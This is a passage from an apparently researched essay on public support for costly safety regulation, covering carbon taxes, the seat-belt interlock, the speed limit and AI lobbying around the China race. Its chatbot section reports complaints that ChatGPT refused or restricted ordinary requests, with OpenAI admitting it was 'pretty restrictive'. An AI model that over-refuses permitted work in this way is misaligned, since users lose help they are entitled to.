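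This may be because people think it unfair to pay when others don't, or because they expect an agreement with few members to do little for the climate. Bechtel and Scheve found some support for both explanations. In a game with real gift cards, some people made what they gave a stranger depend on what the stranger gave them. These people were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries as others were. The number of countries also mattered more than twice as much to people who strongly favored climate cooperation as to people who favored it less. The strong supporters cared much less about cost, so the same cost mainly reduced support among people who were already lukewarm about the goal.

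Better design can partly make up for a climate agreement's cost. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013) reports that changing an agreement's features raised support from 29% to 47% among Americans, and from a minority to a majority in the other three countries.

All these results describe how people react when researchers tell them a cost. Outside an experiment, voters have to estimate the cost themselves, and their estimates can be badly wrong.

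### French beliefs about a carbon tax

The French government froze its carbon tax after the yellow vest protests began in late 2018 over rising fuel taxes. For *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, Douenne and Fabre (2020) surveyed 3,002 people a few months later about a different carbon tax. It would add €0.11 to the price of a liter of gasoline and return the money to the public by paying every adult €110 a year.

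Douenne and Fabre used official data on household spending to estimate that 70% of households would gain money, but only 14% of respondents thought theirs would. After adjusting for household size, the average household would gain €24 a year, but respondents expected to lose €89. Of the respondents, 10% approved of the reform and 70% rejected it.

The researchers then tried to correct these beliefs. They told some respondents whether a household like theirs would gain or lose, based on its heating, home size and driving, and said that the estimate was right in five cases out of six. Only 12% of those who had expected to lose but would probably gain accepted the estimate, compared with 82% of those who had expected to gain but would probably lose. The second group was small, so its true figure could be anywhere from 65% to 91%, but even 65% is far above 12%.

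People might reasonably reject an estimate if they know something about their own spending that the researchers don't. To check this, Douenne and Fabre looked at households whose expected gains or losses were so large that the estimate was almost certainly right. Those respondents were no more likely to accept it. Others may have distrusted the researchers or assumed that they were the one case in six where the estimate was wrong.

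People who rejected the tax reform at the start were less likely to accept a correction than those who approved of it, and this difference was larger among better-educated people. So part of the link between expecting a loss and opposing the tax exists because opposition influenced what people believed. Similarly, someone who already dislikes AI regulation could adopt the China argument as a respectable reason for opposing it.

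To measure the effect in the other direction, the researchers randomly varied what people expected to gain by describing versions of the reform that paid only the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of adults. Someone just above the poorest third might see the 30% version, which would pay them nothing, or the 40% version, which would give them a payment. People in the two groups have similar incomes, so a difference in their support should come from what they expect to gain.

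The payment changed the expectations of only some people, so the rise in acceptance has to be divided by the share of people whose expectations changed. If, for example, eligibility for the payment convinces 14 people in 100 that they would not lose, and acceptance of the reform rises by 7 people in 100, then each changed belief raises the chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points. With the real data, Douenne and Fabre estimated an effect of about 50 points for the belief that one would not lose financially and 40 for the belief that the tax would reduce emissions. These estimates count "don't know" as acceptance, and they apply to people whose beliefs the experiment could change, who may be more open-minded than the rest.

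Beliefs about cost can greatly affect support even when facts do little to change those beliefs. Douenne and Fabre estimate that approval could reach 90% if everyone held accurate views of the reform's effects on their own finances, the poor and the environment. But they had no way to correct everyone's views. For instance, telling respondents that the reform would help the poor did not increase the share who believed it.

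The timing probably made opinion unusually hostile. Before and after the protests, about half of the French public accepted an increase in the carbon tax when pollsters gave no details. The survey also described the reform as one the government was studying, which may have put off people who had protested against the government that winter.

### Which beliefs matter in 20 countries

A much larger survey allows a comparison between expecting a personal loss and expecting harm to the economy, which is closer to the fear that AI rules will hold a country back. Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Climate Change*, surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries in 2021 and early 2022. They asked about a ban on combustion-engine cars, a green infrastructure program, and a carbon tax that would pay for equal cash transfers. They then estimated how much of the variation in support each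 belief could account for:

| Belief or attitude | Share of variation in support |
|---|---|
| My own household would lose | 14.5% |
| The policies would reduce emissions | 14.0% |
| The policies would reduce pollution | 10.1% |
| Low-income earners would lose | 8.3% |
| The policies would help the economy | 4.4% |
| Worry about climate change | 4.2% |
| Trust in government | 1.6% |

Expecting one's own household to lose was more than three times as important as the belief about the economy. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because people who think a policy will damage the economy may conclude that their own household will suffer, and some of the influence of the economic belief would then be counted under the household one. Beliefs about whether the policies would work mattered more than either, if those about emissions and pollution are combined.

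These are correlations, so some people may have adjusted their beliefs to suit their opinions, as in France. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested for this by paying 1,000 Americans for correct answers. The payments had almost no effect on the answers or on the correlation between beliefs and support. This makes it less likely that people knowingly gave answers that suited their opinions, but payment would not change the answers of people who sincerely held false beliefs that suited their opinions.

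The survey also included an experiment with two videos. The first, which showed how climate change would affect the viewer's country, made people more concerned and more willing to sign a petition, but had little effect on their support for the three policies. The second explained in five minutes how the policies work and who would gain or lose. It increased support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. On average, support rose by 27% relative to people who saw no video, which would be 10 percentage points where support starts at 37%, as it did across the high-income countries.

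The second video told viewers how much the price of gasoline would rise, and that electric cars could be more expensive and have a shorter range. Support rose anyway, probably because viewers also learned what they would get in return. The share who thought poor people would gain from the carbon tax went from 30% to 47%.

This video worked in France, where the earlier corrections had failed. It explained step by step why a poor household gets back more than it pays, whereas Douenne and Fabre told people in one sentence how the policy would affect their own finances. People may find it easier to accept a conclusion when they can follow the reasoning. Or the difference may be timing, since Douenne and Fabre ran their study soon after mass protests and the French may have calmed down by 2021.

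### German opinion before and after the energy crisis

Nuclear power is a closer match to AI in one respect, because Germany's phase-out was meant to prevent accidents. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 54% of Germans supported Chancellor Angela Merkel's decision to close the country's reactors by the end of 2022, according to Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out, says survey* (2023). Brussels Signal's *Majority of Germans want return to nuclear power, survey says* (2025) reports that parliament voted for it by a majority of 85%.

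Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then drove up energy prices. Fearing a shortage, the government kept the last three reactors running until April 2023, according to DW's *Atomausstieg trotz Energiekrise* (2023). In a poll for the broadcaster ARD just before they closed, only a third of Germans thought it was right to close them. Almost 60% opposed the closure, according to Statista (2023).

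Support had fallen by about 20 points in 12 years. The energy crisis is an obvious cause, but these two polls cannot show how much of the fall it explains. Memories of Fukushima had also faded, and climate change had given supporters of nuclear power a new argument. The questions were different too, and it is easier to approve of a plan to close reactors by a date more than 11 years away than to approve of closing them that weekend.

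Other polls show how much the wording matters:

- In early 2023, 71% of Germans supported the continued use of nuclear energy and 29% wanted to end it, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *German public supports nuclear power* (2023). The survey came from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Merkel's party, the Christian Democrats. By then the party wanted to keep the reactors running.
- In a 2026 survey by the SINUS-Institut and YouGov, 52% favored nuclear power for the sake of a secure energy supply, 50% for lower electricity costs and 44% for the climate. But when people said which energy sources they wanted Germany to use, only 39% named nuclear power, compared with 62% for solar.

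Support for nuclear power was 11 points higher when the question mentioned cheaper electricity than when it listed nuclear power among other energy sources.

Views differed sharply by party in the 2026 survey, with 80% of Green voters thinking the phase-out was right and 90% of voters for the far-right AfD thinking it was wrong. Even in the month the last reactors closed, only 17% of Germans named energy supply among the country's most important problems, and 14% named inflation, according to infratest dimap's *ARD-DeutschlandTREND April 2023* (2023).

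Germans may have turned against the nuclear phase-out because the war made every power station more valuable, including the three due to close, even though the phase-out did not cause the jump in prices in 2022. Support for AI rules could fall in the same way if China overtook the United States for reasons unrelated to American regulation. Voters could turn against the rules without blaming them for the loss if they believed the country could no longer risk giving anything up.

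### Faster vaccine trials and faster approval

Polls in 2020 found that more Americans worried about regulators approving a COVID-19 vaccine too fast than too slowly. This was during a pandemic, when the argument that slow safety testing can cost lives should have been especially persuasive.

In *Broad cross-national public support for accelerated COVID-19 vaccine trial designs*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2021) seem at first to have found the opposite. In May 2020, they surveyed 5,920 people in eight countries and territories, including the United States, Britain and South Africa. Some respondents compared a standard trial with a challenge trial, in which scientists deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the virus. Of these respondents, 75% chose the challenge trial. Others compared the standard sequence of trials with a faster, integrated one, in which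 many more volunteers receive the vaccine before an earlier round of safety testing is complete. Of this second group, 63% chose the integrated sequence.

Both findings can be true. Someone can sensibly want faster testing but object to less testing, because the two put different people at risk. In a challenge trial, a small number of young, healthy volunteers agree to take a risk, and everyone else gets a tested vaccine sooner. If regulators approve a vaccine too quickly, the whole public takes the risk, including poll respondents.

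The study's details fit this explanation. Respondents rated the challenge trial slightly more ethical than the standard one (72% against 68%) and said they would be more likely to take a vaccine tested that way. The integrated trial, which relaxes a safety check, was less popular, and respondents were slightly less willing to take the resulting vaccine.

The survey's wording may have increased support for the faster trials, however. *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials* criticizes the survey for presenting challenge trials as certain to save time and hundreds of thousands of lives, when neither benefit is guaranteed. Respondents also read that a volunteer was very unlikely to die. *Public attitudes to a human challenge study with SARS-CoV-2* reports that a British survey still found 69% in favor when it asked only whether a coronavirus challenge study should take place.

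Broockman and colleagues also randomly varied how much time the faster trial would save, from two to six months, but this made little difference to people's choices. In the climate experiments, by contrast, support fell steadily as the monthly bill rose. People may find money easier to judge than time, or saving two months may already have seemed enough to justify the risk in a pandemic. If the first explanation is right, voters might react to news that a rule delays AI without caring much whether the delay is two weeks or five months.

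### What carries over to AI

The costs in these cases fall on different people, and some are much easier to notice than others:

| Policy | Who pays | Personal or national | How visible the cost is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | People who drive or heat with fossil fuels | Personal | Very, at the pump; the payment in return is easier to overlook |
| Climate agreement | The average household, in the experiments | Personal | Researchers stated it in money |
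| Nuclear phase-out | Households and companies that buy electricity | Both | Visible on the bill, though the war also raised prices |
| Slower vaccine testing | People who fall ill or lose work while they wait | Both | Very, through daily reports of deaths |
| AI safety rule | Developers, people who would have used better AI sooner, and the country if a rival gains | Mostly national | Hardly at all |

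Expecting to lose money personally had the largest measured effect on support, about 50 points in France. The effect is probably far smaller for AI, because most people would not expect an AI testing requirement to cost their household money. The belief about the economy in the 20-country survey is a better comparison, and it accounted for less than a third as much variation in support as the expectation of a personal loss.

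An advertisement about a patient waiting for a diagnostic tool might make the effect of AI safety requirements feel personal, but voters would still have to imagine the AI they were missing, whereas drivers see the price of fuel every week. Workers at AI companies have more direct reasons to worry. *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods* (Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve, 2017) found that people in heavily polluting industries were 7 points less likely than others to support climate cooperation. But AI developers employ too few people for a gap of that size to change national opinion.

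Climate research suggests that opponents of AI rules would persuade more people by arguing that the rules won't work than by arguing that they cost too much. Beliefs about whether climate policies would reduce emissions and pollution accounted for about 24% of the variation in support. People were also less willing to pay when few other countries took part. Similarly, a voter who thinks that China will build dangerous AI whatever Americans do has reason to oppose an American rule as unfair and pointless. If voters reason this way, an agreement that also bound China should be more popular than a national rule with the same cost, provided that voters trusted China to comply.

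Corrections might work better for AI than they did in France, where people rejected good news about the carbon tax partly because they opposed it. AI has not yet produced a protest movement like the Yellow Vests. But many Americans who support AI rules have probably never thought about the drawbacks. If they accept bad news as readily as the French respondents did, an advertisement claiming that a rule will delay AI by a year could cause a loss of support that a later fact-check would not reverse.

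The effect could even reverse for AI, because most Americans think it is developing too fast. The claim that a rule will slow AI down may therefore please as many voters as it alarms. In contrast, hardly anyone wants a higher fuel bill for its own sake, and drivers have sometimes forced governments to withdraw rules that inconvenienced them.

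## Cars, speed limits and chatbots: safety rules whose costs people felt

Most voters would hardly notice the drawbacks of an AI testing requirement, but two safety rules inconvenienced American drivers in 1974. One required new cars to have a device that could stop them from starting, and the other was a national speed limit that made long trips slower. Congress ended the device requirement after 14 months but kept the speed limit, in some form, until 1995.

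### The seat-belt interlock

Federal rules required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, but few people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted airbags or belts that fastened themselves. When those were delayed, it required an ignition interlock as a stopgap on new cars from August 15, 1973, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). If a sensor detected someone in a front seat, the engine would not start until that person had buckled the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. People had to do this each time they sat down, so they could no longer leave the belt fastened behind the seat.

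At first the interlock greatly increased belt use. For *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), observers recorded belt use in 19 cities. In February 1974, 64% of drivers and front passengers in 1974 models wore both belts. In 1973 models, which had only a warning light and buzzer, the share stayed between 3% and 6% all year.

By November, belt use had fallen to 41% in the 1974 models, partly because drivers had learned to disable or bypass the interlock. In telephone interviews with 2,226 owners and drivers, 33% said someone had disabled the interlock on their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% bypassed it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs. Overall, 59% had an unfavorable impression of the interlock and 36% a favorable one.

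NHTSA had some warning of this. Before the rule took effect, it paid for a test in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock, about 50% with only a reminder, and 23% with neither. The difference between the interlock and the reminders was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car, and owners later reported almost exactly that share of interlocks as disabled.

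Drivers complained to Congress, and the House voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement. TIME's *Safety* attributes the vote to the "volume and vehemence" of constituents' mail. The law of October 27, 1974, banned the interlock and any belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Gerald Ford called the interlock "intensely unpopular with the American motorist" and an unacceptable government intrusion. He still urged everyone to buckle up.

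The short reminder that replaced the interlock had almost no effect on belt use. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of rental drivers with the new reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. In a later NHTSA survey reported by Automotive Fleet, 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1% of those driving 1976 models. Congress relaxed the ban in 2012, but as of November 2024, *49 U.S.C. § 30124* still barred regulators from requiring an interlock.

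### Why drivers rejected it

Faulty equipment explains some of the hostility. In the telephone interviews, 19% of drivers said their interlock had malfunctioned, most often by preventing the car from starting after they had fastened the belt. About half of them were still driving with the fault. But even if everyone who reported a malfunction disliked the interlock, at least 40% of all drivers disliked it without reporting one.

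The belts were also uncomfortable. Only 31% of drivers called the shoulder harness comfortable, and those who reported the least discomfort wore belts more than twice as often as those who reported the most. Drivers might have tolerated the same interlock with a more comfortable belt. But drivers who resented the interlock may have been quicker to complain about the belt.

Ford said drivers objected to the government forcing them to buckle up. Richard Nixon had resigned over Watergate that August, so distrust of Washington may have strengthened their objection. But a general revolt against safety regulation would not explain Congress's other actions. According to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), the law that ended the interlock also required manufacturers to repair safety defects for free, ordered new standards for school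 buses and gave regulators more power to demand information from carmakers. Two months later, Congress made the 55 mph speed limit permanent.

Because of the backlash, the same law also gave Congress 60 days to block any future rule requiring airbags or automatic belts, although no driver had yet been subject to such a rule.

### Airbags and seat-belt laws

People don't have to do anything for airbags to protect them. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred a requirement for automatic protection over interlocks or laws that would make them wear seat belts, by two to one.

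Fewer people wanted airbags when they had to pay for them. Loux, Hersey and colleagues (1986), in *National Understanding and Acceptance of Occupant Protection Systems*, surveyed 1,213 people who drove or rode in cars. Half would have chosen airbags in a rental car at no extra cost, but only a third would have paid about $300 to have them in their next car. A 1983 survey found that 55% would buy airbags at $100, 42% at $350 and 18% at $1,000. Even among people who preferred airbags, 74% thought one might inflate by mistake.

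The government required automatic protection anyway, starting with some 1987 models. Carmakers first installed self-fastening belts, which drivers found cumbersome, then switched to airbags, which Congress eventually made compulsory. Buyers paid for an airbag once, as part of the price of a car, and could then forget about it. Evidently, people who said in a survey that they wouldn't pay for a safety feature did not necessarily fight a law that required it.

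Seat-belt laws, by contrast, restrict drivers every time they get into a car, as the interlock did. New York passed the first in 1984. By 1992, 42 states had one, and belt use had risen from 14% to 62%, according to the Transportation Research Board. In the survey by Loux and colleagues, 80% of people in states with a belt law favored it, and 74% of people elsewhere said they would favor one. People may have come to like the laws after living with them, or states where the laws were already popular may have passed them first.

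A belt law is also easier to put up with than an interlock, because an unbelted driver can still start the car. Many early laws let police ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason.

Voters in two states nevertheless repealed their belt laws in November 1986. The margin in Nebraska was as small as 720 votes out of more than 500,000, according to TIME. A state senator later told the Nebraska Legislature that an unpopular plan to merge schools was on the same ballot and that people tend to vote "no" on everything. With a margin that small, almost any factor could have decided the result.

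Massachusetts voters repealed the state's seat belt law by 53% to 47%, although 61% of adults in a survey that summer had said they would vote to keep it. *Repeal of the Massachusetts Seat Belt Law* reports a follow-up survey that reached most of the same people after the vote. Supporters and opponents had been equally likely to vote, but 15% of supporters had switched sides, compared with 4% of opponents. If everyone who wasn't a supporter in the summer was an opponent, this switching would have cut support from 61% to about 53%, enough to keep the law. People who refused to take the first survey may account for the rest of the gap, since a separate survey of such households found that they leaned toward repeal.

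The switching suggests that support for the law was softer than opposition to it. A talk-radio host had led the repeal campaign, according to Claims Journal's *Study Finds That While More in Massachusetts Buckle up, State Still Lags* (2016), so some supporters may have switched because of arguments rather than the nuisance of wearing a belt. The Marist Poll cites a 1985 study, commissioned by carmakers, in which 86% of Americans believed that belts saved lives but only 41% used them. Opponents of belt laws told Loux and colleagues that they objected mainly to the infringement of their rights.

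After the repeal, Massachusetts passed a new seat belt law, which voters upheld in November 1994, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Question 2, Require the Wearing Seat Belts Referendum (1994)*. AAA Northeast reports that about 92% of people nationwide now wear seat belts.

### The 55 mph speed limit

Congress set a national speed limit of 55 mph in January 1974 to save fuel during the Arab oil embargo. Traffic deaths fell from 55,511 in 1973 to 46,402 in 1974. People also drove less that year, but the Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984) credits the limit with preventing 3,000 to 5,000 deaths, because traffic moved more slowly and at more even speeds.

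The main drawback was longer driving time, about seven extra hours a year for the average driver. The board estimated that drivers nationwide spent a combined 40 or so additional years on the road for each life saved, and that the average person killed in a crash would otherwise have lived another 41 years. That is about one extra year of driving for each year of life saved.

In Gallup's polls, most Americans favored the speed limit, with 73% in support in 1974, 81% in 1980 and 76% in 1982. Segal, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reports that support was down to 66% in 1986 (Segal 1987).

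Yet in 37 states, more than half of the drivers on roads with a 55 mph limit exceeded it in 1983. In the 1986 poll, only 17% said they always obeyed the limit, so at least 45% must have favored it while sometimes breaking it.

Supporting the 55 mph limit while breaking it was less hypocritical than it looks. Most people thought driving at 60 was within the spirit of the law, and only 18% thought police should start writing tickets as soon as a driver passed 55. The limit also slowed down people who broke it. Average speeds on rural interstate highways were 59 mph in 1983, compared with 65 before the limit.

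Polls and traffic counts also measure different groups. Someone who drives 40,000 miles a year counts once in a poll but appears on the road far more often than someone who drives 2,000. A 1980 survey shows how much this matters:

| Miles driven in the past year | Favored keeping the 55 mph limit |
|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 89% |
| 2,000–5,000 | 82% |
| 5,000–10,000 | 80% |
| 10,000–15,000 | 78% |
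| 15,000–20,000 | 79% |
| 20,000–30,000 | 69% |
| More than 30,000 | 54% |

Drivers who lost the most time supported the limit least, as the model of support predicts, though roughly half of them still wanted to keep it. Lost time may not explain the whole difference, because men were less likely than women to favor the limit (66% against 84% in 1982) and may also have driven more. The group that lost the most time contained only 105 drivers, so its figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

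Getting caught didn't obviously turn people against the law either. The share who said police had stopped them for exceeding 55 mph rose from 19% in 1981 to 29% in 1982, while support for the law barely changed, from 75% to 76%. Some of the people who were stopped may have changed their minds, but not enough to affect overall support.

### Why the limit ended

In 1987, after a House vote of 217 to 206, Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates. It repealed the national limit in 1995. A 1985 survey for the American Automobile Association suggests that most people did not want the first change. In that survey, 72% wanted to keep the limit, and 55% opposed raising it even on rural interstates.

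The end of the fuel shortage removed the original reason for the limit, but fuel does not seem to have been the main influence on public support. Support fell between 1977 and 1979, to 71%, even though a second oil crisis began in 1979. Cheap oil and a decade of slow driving could each have contributed to the fall in support by 1986.

Resentment of Washington was strongest in the West, where people drive long distances on empty roads. Westerners had a reasonable case, since each life saved on rural interstates required about 97 years of extra driving, compared with 14 to 31 years on other types of road. The Los Angeles Times (1995) quotes the president of Montana's automobile association on the local "thumbing of the nose" at federal regulations, though he wanted some speed limit himself. Yet 72% of Westerners favored the 55 mph limit in 1982, and in 1979, 68% of drivers nationwide wanted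 the same maximum in every state.

A small group that cared a great deal may have mattered more than average opinion. The National Motorists Association, founded in 1982 to repeal the national speed limit, claims much of the credit in *Fourteen-Year Battle Ends National Speed Limit*, though a campaign group has reason to exaggerate its influence. The association says nobody took it seriously at first because polls showed 80% support for the limit. The polls described in this section stop nine years before the full repeal, so they can't show whether most Americans still wanted the limit by then.

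Even the results of the repeal are disputed. Heavy Duty Trucking cites an insurance industry study estimating that deaths rose 15% on interstates and freeways in 24 states that raised their limits. The Cato Institute, which favors less regulation, notes that the national traffic death rate reached a record low in 1997. Both can be true, because safer cars and roads could have lowered the national rate while faster driving made some highways deadlier than they would otherwise have been.

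### Chatbot refusals and restrictions

Users notice immediately when a chatbot refuses a request, just as drivers noticed when their engine wouldn't start. People in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues disliked refusals, and ChatGPT users have also complained about other restrictions.

In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some sensitive conversations in ChatGPT to a different model, which reasons for longer before it answers. Some users complained that they had chosen one model and received another. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said the company would relax the restrictions in most cases.

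Altman's statement is good evidence that OpenAI thought its safety measures had made the product worse for some people. But he gave no figure for "many users", and OpenAI had a reason to loosen restrictions because it wants people to keep using its product. The statement also doesn't prove that complaints caused the change. Altman's stated reason was that OpenAI had reduced the serious risks and had new tools for dealing with them.

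Online complaints are a poor guide to how many users agree with them. If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in a thousand is angry about a restriction, that is 500,000 people, enough to fill a forum with complaints. Users who never encounter the restriction, or who get a better answer because of it, have little reason to post. A useful study would survey a random sample of users, including those whose conversations the company had rerouted, and check whether those users later used the chatbot less.

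Some safety measures are much harder to notice. A person who uses Kimi K3.1 Pro for financial research would probably never find out that Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training. Security teams would notice, so they are like the drivers who covered more than 30,000 miles a year.

### Whether annoyance turns into opposition to law

The interlock is the clearest case of people turning their annoyance with a product against a law. Drivers knew that the government had required it, they could not buy a new car without either an interlock or automatic protection, and Congress could repeal the requirement with one vote. ChatGPT's restrictions, by contrast, were OpenAI's own choice, so an annoyed user could complain to the company or try a competitor's chatbot. If a law made every chatbot refuse the same requests, switching would no longer help, and lawmakers might get complaints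 like those they received in 1974.

National polls show no sign of this yet. In Gallup's spring 2025 survey, taken before the routing began, 9% chose speed over safety, and the same share did in Quinnipiac's September 2026 survey. The two questions differed, and neither pollster asked about refusals, so the polls could have missed a small backlash among frequent users.

Case histories can't establish how often annoyance leads to repeal. People remember the seat-belt interlock because Congress abolished it, while hardly anyone studies the many rules that people complained about and then accepted. Several causes also changed at once in each case. In 1974 the interlock was unreliable, the belts were uncomfortable and the president was distrusted, and no one can know whether fixing any one of these would have saved the rule. Researchers could have learned more by comparing the opinions of drivers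 whose interlocks worked and drivers whose interlocks failed, though people who hated the device may also have been more likely to report a fault.

For ordinary users, most alignment-related regulation would be more like the airbag than the interlock, because laboratories would do the testing and write the safety frameworks where users wouldn't see it. A backlash is more likely if companies respond to a law by making their chatbots refuse more requests. Users would notice the refusals and might blame the law, even though it never specifically required them.

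## How the argument works on lawmakers, campaigns and elections

Few voters would write to Congress about an AI testing requirement the way drivers did about the seat-belt interlock, so lawmakers are likely to hear about it mainly from companies, advocacy groups and donors. If one of them convinces a committee chair that a rule would help China, the rule can fail even though most voters want it.

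### How few people vote on AI

Political scientists call the importance of an issue to voters its salience, and for AI it is low. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,004 likely voters picked the country's biggest and second-biggest issues from a list. AI came first for 2% and second for another 2%, while 45% put the cost of living in one of the two places. The share was even smaller when voters could name any issue they liked. Fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centers mattered most to their vote in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

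Yet 66% of Americans wanted more AI regulation in October and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even among people who love the technology, 57% wanted more regulation. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its result is close to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's.

A hypothetical House race shows how a candidate could ignore that majority. Out of 300,000 voters, Puck's 4% would be 12,000 people. If they split as Navigator's respondents did, about 7,900 want more regulation and 1,400 want less, a difference of 6,500. Most of these people already prefer one party for other reasons. If one in ten would switch sides over AI, a candidate who opposes rules would lose a net 650 or so votes to the opponent. That would change the margin by about 1,300 votes, or 0.4 percentage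 points, which would decide only a very close race. The real effect could be larger, because people who rank AI so high may want rules more than the average person.

AI could also become a higher priority for the public. Navigator asked people to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, and the share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. AI was then about level with crime and taxes, though far behind inflation at 61%. The rise is hard to dismiss because Navigator was comparing its own polls. The 21% isn't comparable with Puck's 4%, however, because people who can choose five issues have room for ones they care about less.

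### How the race with China entered lobbying

American companies have invoked a race with China for almost a decade. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the fear of this race to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

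Mark Zuckerberg cited competition with China as an argument against regulation in 2018, when the Senate questioned him about the misuse of Facebook users' data. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

Others have cited the race with China when asking the government to do more. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more research funding, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips the next year. Amodei has argued for tighter controls, saying that China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first. People who believe in the race can therefore still support regulation, since export controls are themselves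 rules that reduce American companies' sales.

Opponents of safety rules used the argument most directly in 2024, against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had written in an earlier essay that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

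Companies then took the argument to the new Trump administration. The day after the inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan, and cited the race as a reason to build data centers faster, buy more AI for the government and loosen copyright limits on training data. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said a patchwork of state laws would "only slow American innovation and give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

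Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Because the China argument supports subsidies, military contracts, export controls and deregulation equally well, it is weak evidence about the effects of any particular safety rule. The companies may still believe it, and it may be correct for some rules.

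Transformer also questions whether the race exists as Washington imagines it. China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, and its government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state push for AGI would need. This is a good reply to people who fear that China will reach AGI first, but a weaker one to Sacks, the former AI czar, because a Chinese laboratory can take customers from a delayed American one whether or not its government cares about AGI. Transformer has an interest here too. It discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, and the article draws on a paper by its author and colleagues.

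Most of these appeals were made to officials, in Senate testimony, an open letter to the president and a reply to a federal consultation. The argument can influence officials even if it doesn't change public opinion.

### What the campaigns told voters

Two networks fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. When it launched in August 2025, it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and would let states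 keep their own laws. Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First. When Anthropic announced the first $20 million, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

Both networks accept some regulation, including protections for children. They disagree most about whether a federal standard should replace state laws.

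Voters would have learned little about this dispute from the advertisements. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. One group funded by Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

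The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same pattern in the Texas primaries, though some ads touched on the argument about innovation. The ad for Gober mentioned his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Another, for the Republican Jessica Steinmann, promised to "promote and advance American innovation". As the Tribune describes them, neither ad said that safety rules would slow AI.

Leading the Future stayed silent on AI regulation, and Public First often did too, probably because few voters think much about the issue. An ad about Trump can move people who have never thought about AI, and the winner will vote on AI bills either way. Leading the Future's donors plainly care about regulation, so its silence could also mean that it expected to lose votes by arguing that safety requirements reduce capability. But that wouldn't explain why Public First often avoided the subject, since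 its position was more popular.

The China argument reached the public through advertising about issues instead of candidates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Build American AI, an advocacy group that favors a federal standard, ran ads against "state-by-state AI rules" and offered supporters a letter asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Marketing agencies also offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a WIRED article excerpted by Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. Such a video could make viewers care more about the lead over China without mentioning any rule, and a politician could later tell them which law endangers it.

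Some candidates on the other side also accepted the idea of an AI race. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat backed by a group aligned with Public First, listed export controls as a way to win it. Alex Mealer, a Republican backed by another such group, told the Tribune that she supported both American dominance over China and uniform national rules that provide safeguards and allow innovation.

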